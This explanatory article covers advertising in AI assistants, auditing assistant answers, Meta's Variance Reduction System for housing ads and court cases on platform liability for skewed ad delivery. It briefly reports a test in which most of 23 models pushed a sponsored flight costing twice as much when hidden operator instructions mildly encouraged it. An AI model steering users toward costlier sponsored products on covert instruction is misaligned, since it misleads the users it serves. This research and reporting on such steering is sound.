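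OpenAI has consistently said that ads don't influence answers, and in May a representative told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported. Other companies take a similar position. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed official documents as of May and found a common pattern of labelled ads visually separate from the answer. It found no publicly documented system that auctions places within the answer's text.

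OpenAI runs its ads on separate services, models and code, which makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a mention in an answer. Ads could still influence answers in other ways, such as if a company trained its answering model to prolong conversations that attract expensive ads, although nothing in the published description suggests that OpenAI does this. A convincing test for ad influence would compare answers to the same questions from accounts with and without ads.

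*Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Amazon barred OpenAI's assistant from crawling its shop while becoming the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT. The separation means that a user could see an Amazon ad under an answer produced without access to Amazon's catalogue. Small shops that an assistant overlooks may have less choice, since an ad may be their only way to appear on the screen.

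Keeping ads separate from answers depends on the company, because the models will promote products if told to. Many businesses build assistants on someone else's model and give it instructions that users don't see. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier test of 23 leading models in which most recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price of the alternative, when those instructions mildly encouraged it. The agents in the mock shop penalized products with a visible "Sponsored" label, so a model may penalize labeled ads and still promote a product when its operator privately asks it to.

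*Just Ask for a Table* used twelve models to test ways that ordinary users could protect themselves. The most effective was adding a short request for a table, which cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table lets users see the alternatives again, much as a results page does, but asking for one helps only users who suspect that something is missing and think to ask.

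### Auditing an answer that changes

The missing-baseline problem is severe in audits of assistants. In the mock shop, the researchers knew all eight products because they had put them there. On the open web, an assistant may link to the pages it used, but companies don't publish the full list of pages it found and rejected, or of those a different query would have found. An auditor might therefore establish that an assistant never names a certain carpenter, but not at which step she was excluded.

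The same question can also produce different names a minute later, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If an assistant names a carpenter in 5% of its answers, someone who asks 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing her name and may wrongly conclude that the assistant excludes her. Personalization adds more variation, because an answer can depend on earlier conversations that the auditor doesn't have. One user's screenshot is therefore weak evidence of what other users see.

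Repetition easily solves the first of these problems. An auditor who asks 2,000 times can estimate the carpenter's 5% to within about one percentage point. Ad audits can rarely collect that many observations, since each one requires a real person to be online and an advertiser to pay. One pair of ads in the LinkedIn audit had only a 50% chance of detecting a gap of 6.5 percentage points, whereas two groups of 24,024 résumés would have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.9 points. The résumé auditors also didn't have to infer anyone's race or gender from a county, because they wrote the names themselves.

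Repeating a test many times gives a precise result for one model, one set of instructions and one wording, but real users phrase their questions in many different ways and bring their own histories. A study of a bare model also may not describe the finished product, because the company adds its own search tools and instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that reproducing a published rate of sponsored recommendations from a paper's text alone was harder than expected. Auditors can make their work easier to check by publishing the exact prompts, settings and code, as Allouah and colleagues did, but outsiders cannot repeat the test once a company withdraws the model.

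## Correcting skewed ad delivery

When an audit finds that an ad's delivery is skewed, the platform or the advertiser can correct it, but doing so costs money. The platform can adjust bids in its auctions, as Meta agreed to do for housing ads in a settlement with the US government. The advertiser can divide its budget between groups, as GetCalFresh did to reach more Spanish speakers.

### The 2022 settlement

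On June 21, 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing ad system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed. It also stopped offering housing advertisers its Special Ad Audience tool, which looked for people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The more consequential term required Meta to make the audience that sees a housing ad more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to do this and chose to extend it to job and credit ads.

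Meta had already tried simpler measures. After an earlier settlement, in 2019, it stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. It also began removing inputs such as self-reported gender from the models that deliver these ads in the US and Canada. But Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that delivery can differ between groups even when targeting and inputs are neutral. VRS therefore measures who has seen an ad and is meant to reduce any imbalance, whatever the cause.

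### How VRS measures skew

The system compares two ratios for each group:

eligible ratio = group's impressions of all ads ÷ eligible audience's impressions of all ads

delivery ratio = group's impressions of this ad ÷ all impressions of this ad

The eligible ratio covers everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days. It gives more weight to people who use Meta heavily. If an audience contains 100 men who each saw 200 ads that month and 100 women who each saw 300, the women's eligible ratio is 60%, although they are half of the audience.

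Meta calls the gap between the two sets of ratios "variance", which here doesn't have its usual statistical meaning:

variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and the delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the ad to match its eligible audience. The formula halves the sum because each impression moved narrows the gap for both groups.

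The same formula works for race, which VRS divides into Black, Hispanic, white and other. If those groups' eligible ratios are 0.15, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.10, and their delivery ratios are 0.10, 0.15, 0.65 and 0.10, the variance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.1 again.

Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates it with BISG, using the same 50% cut-off that mislabelled many North Carolina voters. Because such errors tend to hide real skew, VRS may stop correcting an ad too early.

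### How VRS changes the bid

VRS does not adjust bids during an ad's first k impressions. Meta has not disclosed the value of k. VRS then counts the viewers by age, gender and estimated race, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. If the viewers' demographics differ from the ad's eligible ratios, VRS starts adjusting the ad's bids for particular viewers. It measures again after every k impressions and can change how it adjusts the bids each time.

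VRS adjusts an ad's score by multiplying its bid. In the earlier auction example, an employer's job ad scored 0.050 with viewer B and lost to a rival ad that scored 0.055. If VRS multiplied the employer's bid by 1.2, the job ad would score 0.060 and B would see it.

VRS has to choose which people to raise an ad's bid for without access to any individual's age, gender or race. It uses a numerical summary of the ads and other content each person has interacted with. Before launch, Meta trained it in simulations to learn which adjustments tended to reduce variance for different kinds of summary. Meta acknowledges that the summaries are likely to correlate with demographics to some extent. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using demographics directly.

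Ads with few impressions are harder to correct because VRS has fewer chances to adjust their delivery. In Meta's illustration, with k set at 15, VRS gets 1,000 rounds to find an approach that works for an ad with 15,000 impressions, but only 10 for an ad with 150. A smaller k would allow more rounds but would make it easier to infer information about individual viewers.

### The targets

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it had agreed on targets with Meta that would take effect in stages that year. The table shows the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit in every four-month reporting period.

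| Size of ad | Gender variance up to 5% | Gender variance up to 10% | Race variance up to 5% | Race variance up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from figures that Meta supplies. It has no direct access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads, so it can catch arithmetic mistakes more easily than mistakes in the underlying counts. It also receives no information about ad costs.

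### An independent test

Imana, Shen and colleagues filled some of these gaps in 2025 with *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They needed to run the same ad with and without VRS, but Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and may reject undeclared ones. They therefore took six ads for other things (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service) and declared them as housing ads in one run but not in the other.

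Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers tested every ad for race and for gender on three lists, which made 36 pairs. They gave the two copies in each pair separate lists so that the copies would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore differ slightly between the copies, which is one reason they repeated each test.

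Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender tests are less informative because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 without VRS.

These figures depend on an eligible ratio that only Meta knows. The researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because the ads are compared with a baseline calculated from their own results. But a separate check supports the estimate. When Meta matched the voter lists to accounts, it found matches for more of the white voters than the Black voters, and the matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white.

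However, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. With a fixed budget, the higher cost per person largely follows from the smaller reach.

Meta says raising a bid this way doesn't necessarily change what an advertiser pays, since the price also depends on rival ads and the ad's quality. That may be true of a single auction, but advertisers in these tests got less for their money on average.

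### Job and credit ads

The researchers then declared the hair product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad, each on three lists. The table shows the share of the audience that was Black.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Credit or job ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

The eligible ratio should have been about the same each time, so VRS corrected most of the skew when Meta treated the ad as housing and much less when Meta treated it as a job or credit offer, with variance staying above 10% in both of those categories. The settlement covers only housing, and Meta has not published targets for the other categories, so it may tolerate more skew there. The test used one unusual ad, and VRS may behave differently with real vacancies. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that VRS would show the sawmill's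 job ad to many more women.

### What the terms leave out

Even full compliance with the settlement might not help the people it was meant to help. Its targets are based on impressions, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as 100 impressions for each group. If the two groups' eligible ratios are equal, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead.

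Every ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. For race, Meta may let 19% of the larger housing ads exceed the 10% limit, and the terms don't restrict which ones. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of these ads, 78.9% of all impressions would go uncorrected, compared with about 19% if it chose the exempt ads at random.

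The 78.9% figure is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that Meta has exempted large advertisers. It also assumes that housing ad spending is as concentrated as political ad spending. Meta's description of VRS suggests that the ads that miss the targets may well be small ones, because small ads give the system fewer rounds in which to adjust. Guidehouse could easily check this, since it receives the number of impressions for each ad. The researchers recommend that it do so, and they suggest separate targets for small and large ads.

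VRS doesn't cover disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn based on the same evaluation. Suppose an audience contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and Meta shows an ad only to the Black men and the white women. Half of the viewers are Black and half are women, so the variance is zero for both race and gender, even though no Black woman has seen the ad.

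### Leveling down

A platform can make two groups equal by giving more to the group that has less or by taking from the group that has more. Leveling down means only taking, so one group loses and the other gains nothing. In the invented example below, an ad targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Leveling down | 20 | 20 | 40 |
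| Equal shares of the same total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Both corrections bring the variance to zero if the eligible ratios are equal, but more women learn about the opportunity only under the correction that keeps the total at 120.

Baumann and colleagues used simulations to work out when a platform would have an incentive to level down. In their model, the platform shows either an opportunity ad or the best alternative, whichever it expects to earn more from. When other advertisers pay much more to reach women than men, the platform loses less money by showing the opportunity ad to fewer men than by showing it to more women in place of expensive ads. In one version of the model, once the alternative ad for women was worth about 12 times the one for men, the most profitable way to treat the sexes equally was to show the opportunity ad to nobody.

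Requiring the total number of impressions to stay the same prevented this. Women then gained the impressions that men lost, and the platform bore the cost by giving up more lucrative ads. Baumann and colleagues warn that a real platform could pass the cost on to advertisers unless regulators stopped it. The settlement's targets do not require total impressions to stay the same.

The tests of VRS found a similar but much milder effect. The hair product ad skewed towards Black users and women, so a correction should have reduced their numbers and increased the numbers of white users and men. In four of the six pairs, both groups' numbers fell. In a fifth pair, one group's numbers fell sharply and the other's did not rise to match. Six pairs of $20 ads can't establish how common this is, but the pattern is consistent with the average fall in reach across all 36 pairs.

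Whether a smaller audience is a loss also depends on the ad. It is bad if fewer people hear about an affordable apartment, but good if fewer people see an ad for a predatory loan.

### What parity costs

Equal delivery can also reduce an ad system's performance when groups respond at different rates. Baumann and colleagues simulated this with men who clicked on an ad 4.8% of the time on average and women who clicked 0.5% of the time. They compared three definitions of fairness:

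- **Statistical parity.** The same share of men and women see the ad. This is close to the aim of VRS.
- **Equality of opportunity.** Among people who would click on the ad, the same share of men and women see it.
- **Predictive parity.** Among people who see the ad, the same share of men and women click on it.

Statistical parity reduced the platform's earnings from the auctions in which the ad competed by 4%. Predictive parity reduced them by about 0.01%, and equality of opportunity by a similarly small amount. These two rules had little effect on earnings largely because they barely changed how the ad was delivered. The uncorrected system already produced similar click rates among the men and women who saw the ad, and enforcing either rule barely narrowed the gap in how many of each saw it. Predictive parity would do little for a woman who would have applied for the sawmill job but whom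 the software predicted was unlikely to apply.

The 4% figure comes from an extreme case in which men were almost ten times as likely to click as women. It is also based on the assumption that the platform predicts clicks accurately. If the software underestimates women's interest, as it might when it makes predictions from an ad's picture before anyone has reacted, the loss from showing the ad to more women could be smaller than the model implies, or the change could even bring in more clicks. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) presents an auction design that limits how unevenly an ad can reach different groups. In the paper's tests, even perfect balance caused only a minor loss of revenue.

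Meta raises the same issue from the viewer's side. The agreed baseline ignores differences in interest among eligible people. Meta asks whether a platform should still distribute a job ad evenly if one group is much less interested in that kind of job and doing so might displace ads for jobs the group would prefer. It notes that assessments of hiring account for qualifications and assessments of lending account for financial circumstances.

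*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper by Meta's engineers, uses the eligible audience as the baseline partly because the advertiser's targeting already reflects whom it wants to reach, so the ads should remain reasonably relevant. This reasoning works better for narrow targeting than for an employer that advertises to every adult in the region. It also treats present interest as fixed, although the paper recognizes that interest can reflect past disadvantage, as when women express less interest in physics because they have had fewer role models.

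### Splitting the budget

An advertiser can avoid relying on a hidden correction by running a separate campaign for each group and deciding how much to spend on each. Imana and colleagues compared this with VRS in another 36 pairs of the same six ads. One copy in each pair ran with VRS and a $20 budget. For the other, they divided $20 equally between four campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group.

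The result shows that at least part of the loss under VRS was avoidable, though the researchers don't present budget splitting as a finished solution. They compared splitting with VRS and not with an uncorrected ad, so the result doesn't show that splitting avoids loss entirely. Employers and landlords couldn't use the method themselves because Meta doesn't let them target job or housing ads by gender, but Meta could do it for them with the demographic estimates it already uses in VRS.

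A public agency advertising help for small businesses has more freedom. In early 2025, the state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke split its Google Search campaigns by gender. Google labels each user male, female or unknown. It has less information about people who search without logging in, and earlier research suggests that users labelled unknown are more likely to be poor or non-binary. A campaign aimed only at users labelled male or female would not show ads for a public service to anyone labelled unknown.

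Google lets advertisers target users of unknown gender only together with men or with women. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two arrangements. In one, a campaign for women ran alongside a campaign for men and unknown users. In the other, a campaign for men ran alongside a campaign for women and unknown users. They split the budget equally between the campaigns that included men and those that included women.

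The table shows men's share among users with a gender label. The middle column combines the two campaigns that included unknown users, and the last column combines the two that did not.

| | Original campaign | Split, with unknown users | Split, labelled users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click campaign, spending | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Click campaign, impressions | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversion campaign, impressions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

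Splitting gave the agency more control over its spending than over who saw the ads. In the click campaign, with unknown users included, splitting moved men's share of impressions by only 0.3 percentage points. The 99% confidence interval for that share runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, so there may have been no change. At the scale of the original campaign, a 0.3-point change would mean about 400 more women seeing the ads, a tenth of the estimate for labelled users only. In the conversion campaign, where the original skew was slightly towards women, targeting only labelled users overcorrected and produced a skew towards men.

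Equal spending didn't bring equal delivery because showing ads to women cost more. If a thousand impressions cost $30 for men and $33 for women, equal budgets would give men 52.4% of the impressions. To reach both equally, the agency would have to spend 52.4% of its money on women and keep adjusting that share as prices changed.

Narrower targeting also raised the overall price. A thousand impressions cost least in the original campaign and most in the campaigns for a single gender. Campaigns that included users of unknown gender fell in between. Budget splitting can therefore cost less than VRS but more than making no correction.

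The trial compared results before and after the campaigns were split, without randomization. The original campaigns ran for 31 weeks from April to November 2024, and the split ones ran for six weeks in January and February 2025. Demand for business advice may differ between those seasons, and new campaigns often perform erratically while Google's software learns. There were also users whose gender was unknown. If they were 58% male, as a marketing firm estimates for Google's users as a whole, the skew would be larger than it appears in the table.

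Even so, budget splitting, unlike VRS, lets an agency aim for the make-up of its state's population instead of Meta's eligible audience, or correct for language instead of race. It can also work on other platforms that allow the necessary targeting. But the agency has to monitor the results. In this case, an outside vendor held the data and kept no documentation, so the agency had to ask for figures as it needed them.

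Platform rules can also limit advertisers' attempts to correct skewed delivery. Corpus and Koenecke point out that Google's advertising grants for non-profits cap bids at $2 a click, which could make it harder to reach groups that cost more to reach, and they recommend removing the cap. They also suggest that agencies consider offline outreach. Georgia spent hundreds of thousands of dollars advertising a health insurance programme on Google and Meta and still missed its enrolment target. Evaluators recommended working with public libraries and faith groups instead.

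### After court oversight

Court oversight of VRS was due to end on June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has since kept, weakened or switched off the system. The housing targets gave Meta a legal reason to keep variance low, and the hair product test suggests VRS corrects much less where Meta has no such obligation.

Outsiders could check fairly cheaply whether Meta still makes a correction this large. The 36 pairs of ads that tested VRS had a total budget of $1,440, or $20 per ad. Declaring the hair product ad as housing changed its Black audience share by more than 15 percentage points, so repeating only that comparison on three lists should be enough, and would cost $120.

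## Who is legally responsible for skewed delivery

Even if such a test showed that Meta had dropped its correction, nobody could make the company restore it without first establishing that it was legally responsible for the skew. The landlord chose a neutral audience and may not know who saw the ad. Meta can reply that it only carried the landlord's ad, that US law protects it when it does so, and that it never meant to treat anyone differently. A court therefore has to decide three things:

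- whether delivery is the platform's own conduct or just a way of carrying out the advertiser's order
- whether a legal immunity or the right to free speech protects that conduct
- whether a disparity is unlawful when nobody intended it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Section 230 doesn't mention software that chooses who sees a post, and US courts disagree about whether it covers that choice.

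### Insurance ads in California

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user who wanted to learn about insurance, sued the company for keeping insurance ads from women and older people. She alleged that Facebook let insurers exclude people by age and gender when targeting ads, and that its delivery algorithm then relied heavily on the same two characteristics.

A trial judge dismissed the case. According to *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge considered Facebook's tools neutral. The judge reasoned that the tools might affect some groups more than others, but that the company had not discriminated intentionally and was protected by Section 230 in any case. A California appeals court reinstated the lawsuit in September 2023. Egelko (2023), in *‘Watershed decision’ says Facebook can be sued for steering ads*,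 quotes the court as saying that "Facebook, not the advertisers, classifies users based on their age and gender."

Intent mattered because California's Unruh Civil Rights Act generally covers only intentional discrimination. If a company's software uses age and gender as inputs, the company is treating people differently on purpose, even if its only motive is to sell more ads. This reasoning would be harder to apply to software that never used gender but selected a similar audience based on the pages people had liked.

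The court also let Liapes argue that Facebook had aided and abetted discrimination by advertisers, as ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules That Meta Can't Evade Liability* explains. That argument applies only if an advertiser discriminated. A sawmill that targets its ad to every adult in the region hasn't discriminated, so a woman who never saw the ad would have to show that Facebook itself did.

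The law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the decision in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting*. He argues that the court confused publishing an ad with selling a product, accepted an implausible account of how Liapes looked for insurance, and ignored that life insurers routinely set prices by age and gender. The objection about her search has some force because anyone who wants life insurance can find an insurer in minutes, but it has less force for a job vacancy that closes within days. The objection about prices is weaker, since an insurer that charges older customers more is still offering to sell to them.

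The appeals court decided only that the lawsuit could go ahead, and it assumed for that purpose that Liapes's allegations were true. Her case also involved both ad targeting and ad delivery, so it left open how a court would treat a platform whose advertisers had not excluded anyone.

### College ads in Washington, D.C.

In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights non-profit, sued Meta in the District of Columbia's local court over ad delivery alone. It accused Meta of steering for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Its main evidence was the 2024 audit of education ads. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta shares control of targeting with the advertiser but that Meta alone controls delivery.

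The lawyers also list ways Meta could infer a user's race. People join Facebook groups such as "Black Girls RUN!", pick a skin colour for their avatars, and answer a question about ethnicity on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, where tracking code recorded their clicks for Meta. These examples suggest that Meta could guess many users' race, but they don't establish that its delivery software does so.

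Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2025. Her reasoning in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) begins with the District's Human Rights Act, which forbids a "place of public accommodation" to deny anyone the full and equal enjoyment of its services because of race. A business can qualify as one without having premises in the District or charging for its services.

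The Equal Rights Center argued that personalized ads are a service Meta provides to its users in exchange for their data. On this view, a Black user who doesn't see a public college's ad is a customer who has received a worse service, not an outsider to Meta's deal with the college, so she can have a claim against Meta even if the college did nothing wrong.

Meta wanted the judge to apply a narrower clause of the act, which forbids publishing an ad indicating that a business will refuse certain people. The college ads didn't indicate that, so the claim would have failed. Williams held that the clause didn't apply because the Center was complaining about where Meta had sent the ads, not about their wording.

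Meta also argued that the Center had alleged neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Williams required the Center to name a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. The Center named Meta's use of its delivery algorithm and connected it to Black users being more likely to see certain ads. Williams found this enough for the case to continue, but she did not examine whether relevance could justify the difference.

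Williams let the whole claim proceed, including the charge of intentional discrimination, but her legal analysis of Meta's objection deals only with disparate impact. Some commentary makes the ruling sound broader than it is. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, writes that the court held that the Center had properly alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Brody also writes that the court called the allegations "archetypal", but Williams used that word to describe how closely the complaint followed the elements of the statute.

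The Center made a separate claim under consumer protection law, alleging that Meta tells users it picks ads for their relevance and value but doesn't tell them that race plays a part. The District's law does not require proof that a company intended to mislead consumers or that any consumer was actually misled. Brody compares the claim to two cases from 1968, in which the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by not disclosing that they refused Black tenants. A deception claim could remain available even if courts narrowed disparate impact liability. But a company might be able to resolve it by changing what it tells users, without changing who sees the ads.

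Williams then considered Section 230, following a colleague's earlier ruling that its immunity covers only harms that arise from particular content someone else supplied. The Center did not object to the content of any college's ad, and would have had no reason to sue if Meta had shown the same ad to Black and white users at similar rates. Williams added that Meta could not claim immunity just because it would have had nothing to steer without the advertisers' content, since that reasoning would extend the immunity to almost anything a platform did with a post.

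At this stage the judge had to accept the Center's factual allegations as true, and a plaintiff can meet that standard even when it seems unlikely to win. She did not find that Meta had discriminated. She also did not rule on the First Amendment, so Meta's strongest constitutional argument remains untested in this case. The District's highest court has not decided how Section 230 applies to such disputes, and a trial judge's view doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing.

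### Recommendations as a platform's own speech

A federal appeals court had already allowed claims despite Section 230, on different grounds. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl, died after TikTok's "For You" feed showed her other people's videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. Her mother sued. In August 2024, the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 didn't bar claims about TikTok's choice to recommend the videos, because the recommendations were "TikTok's own expressive activity" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

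In Washington, Williams asked what caused the harm, while the Third Circuit asked whose speech the recommendation was. Under Williams's approach, TikTok could argue that the child's death arose from content other people had made, because the blackout videos were dangerous in themselves. But when a platform steers a harmless job ad away from women, only the pattern of delivery does damage, so a discrimination case can avoid the immunity without establishing that the algorithm's output is the platform's own speech.

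Other federal appeals courts have kept the immunity for recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped the group find supporters. The Second Circuit held that arranging and distributing other people's posts is part of publishing, even when software does it. The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a lawsuit over the radicalization of the gunman who killed nine people at a Black church in Charleston. Meta can cite both rulings when someone sues it over ads. But in both cases, as in *Anderson*, the plaintiffs blamed the algorithm for spreading harmful content, not for showing harmless content to one race more than another.

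The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos, it declined to decide whether Section 230 protected Google. *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, notes that some Ninth Circuit judges took up the issue again in April 2026, in *Doe v. Meta*. Like the Third Circuit, they drew on the Supreme Court's free-speech ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice*, although that ruling did not address Section 230.

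McBrien (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, 2024) welcomes the result in *Anderson*, agreeing that Section 230 should not protect TikTok's own design choices, but objects that the court relied on constitutional law instead of reading the statute carefully. A newspaper editor who picks letters to print exercises her own judgement, yet the letters remain other people's words. Content on a platform can likewise count as the platform's expression under the Constitution and still be information that someone else provided, which is the test in Section 230.

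*Content Culpability in the Age of Algorithms* (2026) relies less on the Constitution. It argues that Congress meant only to stop courts from holding services strictly liable as publishers, and left room for claims against them as distributors. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is traditionally liable only if it knew or had reason to know that it was passing on unlawful material. This could help a plaintiff who had warned a platform about a dangerous video. It would do little for the woman who missed the sawmill job, because the sawmill ad contained nothing unlawful to warn Facebook about.

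### The free-speech defence

*Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court's majority recognized that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A state therefore can't simply order a platform to carry posts it would rather leave out. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts.

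The justices in *Moody* did not decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". The Verge Today's *Tiktok blackout challenge lawsuit appeals court* reported that the Third Circuit had placed TikTok's algorithm in this undecided category. But the court's opinion describes an algorithm that also used age and other demographics, and gives that as a reason to treat the feed as TikTok's expression. This creates a problem for discrimination cases, because a platform that uses a person's sex more directly to choose her ads strengthens the evidence that it discriminates but also moves further from the algorithms *Moody* left undecided.

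Ad delivery seems closer to that undecided category than a moderated feed does. When Meta demotes a post because it finds the content objectionable, it applies a standard of its own. When its auction shows a lumber job to a man, it combines a bid with a prediction about clicks, without anyone at Meta expressing a view on who should work with lumber. Meta could cite its quality score as a standard, since it penalizes clickbait and scams, but the score better explains why an ad does badly with everyone than why it reaches men.

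A platform has to be careful how it describes its ranking, because the description can affect which legal protections apply. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* argues that under *Anderson*, the more a recommendation counts as the platform's own speech, which the First Amendment protects, the less Section 230 covers it. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* describes the result as a victory for speech that increased the risk of liability. The table shows the legal consequences of three ways of describing delivery.

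| How a court describes delivery | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own expression, as in *Anderson* | No immunity | The platform has its best argument for protection |
| Publishing other people's content, as in *Force* | Immunity | The court can dismiss the claim without reaching the issue |
| A service to users, as the Equal Rights Center argues | No immunity, according to Williams | The platform has a weaker argument, which no court has tested in this case |

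A plaintiff who defeats Section 230 immunity by arguing that ad delivery is the platform's own speech gives the platform a First Amendment defence. A plaintiff who calls delivery a service avoids this problem, but Meta can still argue that choosing ads is an editorial judgement. The example of the newspaper editor suggests that a platform can consistently claim both Section 230 and First Amendment protection, although the Third Circuit thought otherwise.

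Discrimination law can apply even to speech. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), a newspaper had printed job ads in separate columns for men and women and argued that where it placed the ads was an editorial decision. The Supreme Court upheld an order to stop, because the ads proposed an illegal transaction. The case resembles the sawmill example, although women reading the newspaper were better off in one respect because they could at least read the men's column. But unlike the sawmill, which asked to reach everyone, the employers in *Pittsburgh Press* had asked for a particular column, and the column headings openly expressed a preference.

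A more recent decision helps the platforms. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its public accommodations law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. That law resembles the one the Equal Rights Center relies on. But the designer objected to the message she would have to write. Meta would not have to write anything to show a college's existing ad to more Black users, and it has not claimed to disagree with the ad.

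### When nobody intended the disparity

A plaintiff who overcame the immunity and free speech defenses would still have trouble proving intent. The audits can show that Facebook's software chose different audiences for similar ads, but not what anyone at Facebook meant to happen. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, and US courts usually assess it in three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity. The defendant then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate need. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet that need.

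In the college case, the need Meta would claim is relevance. According to Brody, the company says it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies will even out at scale. The audits give little support for the second claim, since the paired ads for public and for-profit colleges kept diverging in the same direction. As a less discriminatory alternative, the Center could point to the system Meta built for housing ads under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department. Meta could answer that the system reduces advertisers' reach by about a tenth, and a court would have to decide whether that is too much.

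Brody rejects the relevance defence on principle, citing railway cases. In 1950 the Supreme Court considered a railway that had reserved a few dining-car seats for Black passengers and defended the number by pointing to limited demand. The justices replied that average demand was "no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service". Brody argues that a platform likewise can't justify keeping an ad from one woman by showing that women in general click on it less often.

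The comparison captures what is objectionable about judging people by the behaviour of their group. But the railway applied an explicit racial rule, and the passenger knew that he had no seat. A woman whom an algorithm predicts is unlikely to click has a lower chance of seeing the ad, but may still see it. The railway cases also rested on a statute about common carriers, so courts could borrow their reasoning, but the rule does not bind Meta.

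Since 2025 the federal government has opposed disparate-impact liability. That April, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to eliminate it as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. People can still sue on their own behalf, because these measures don't repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it applies to housing.

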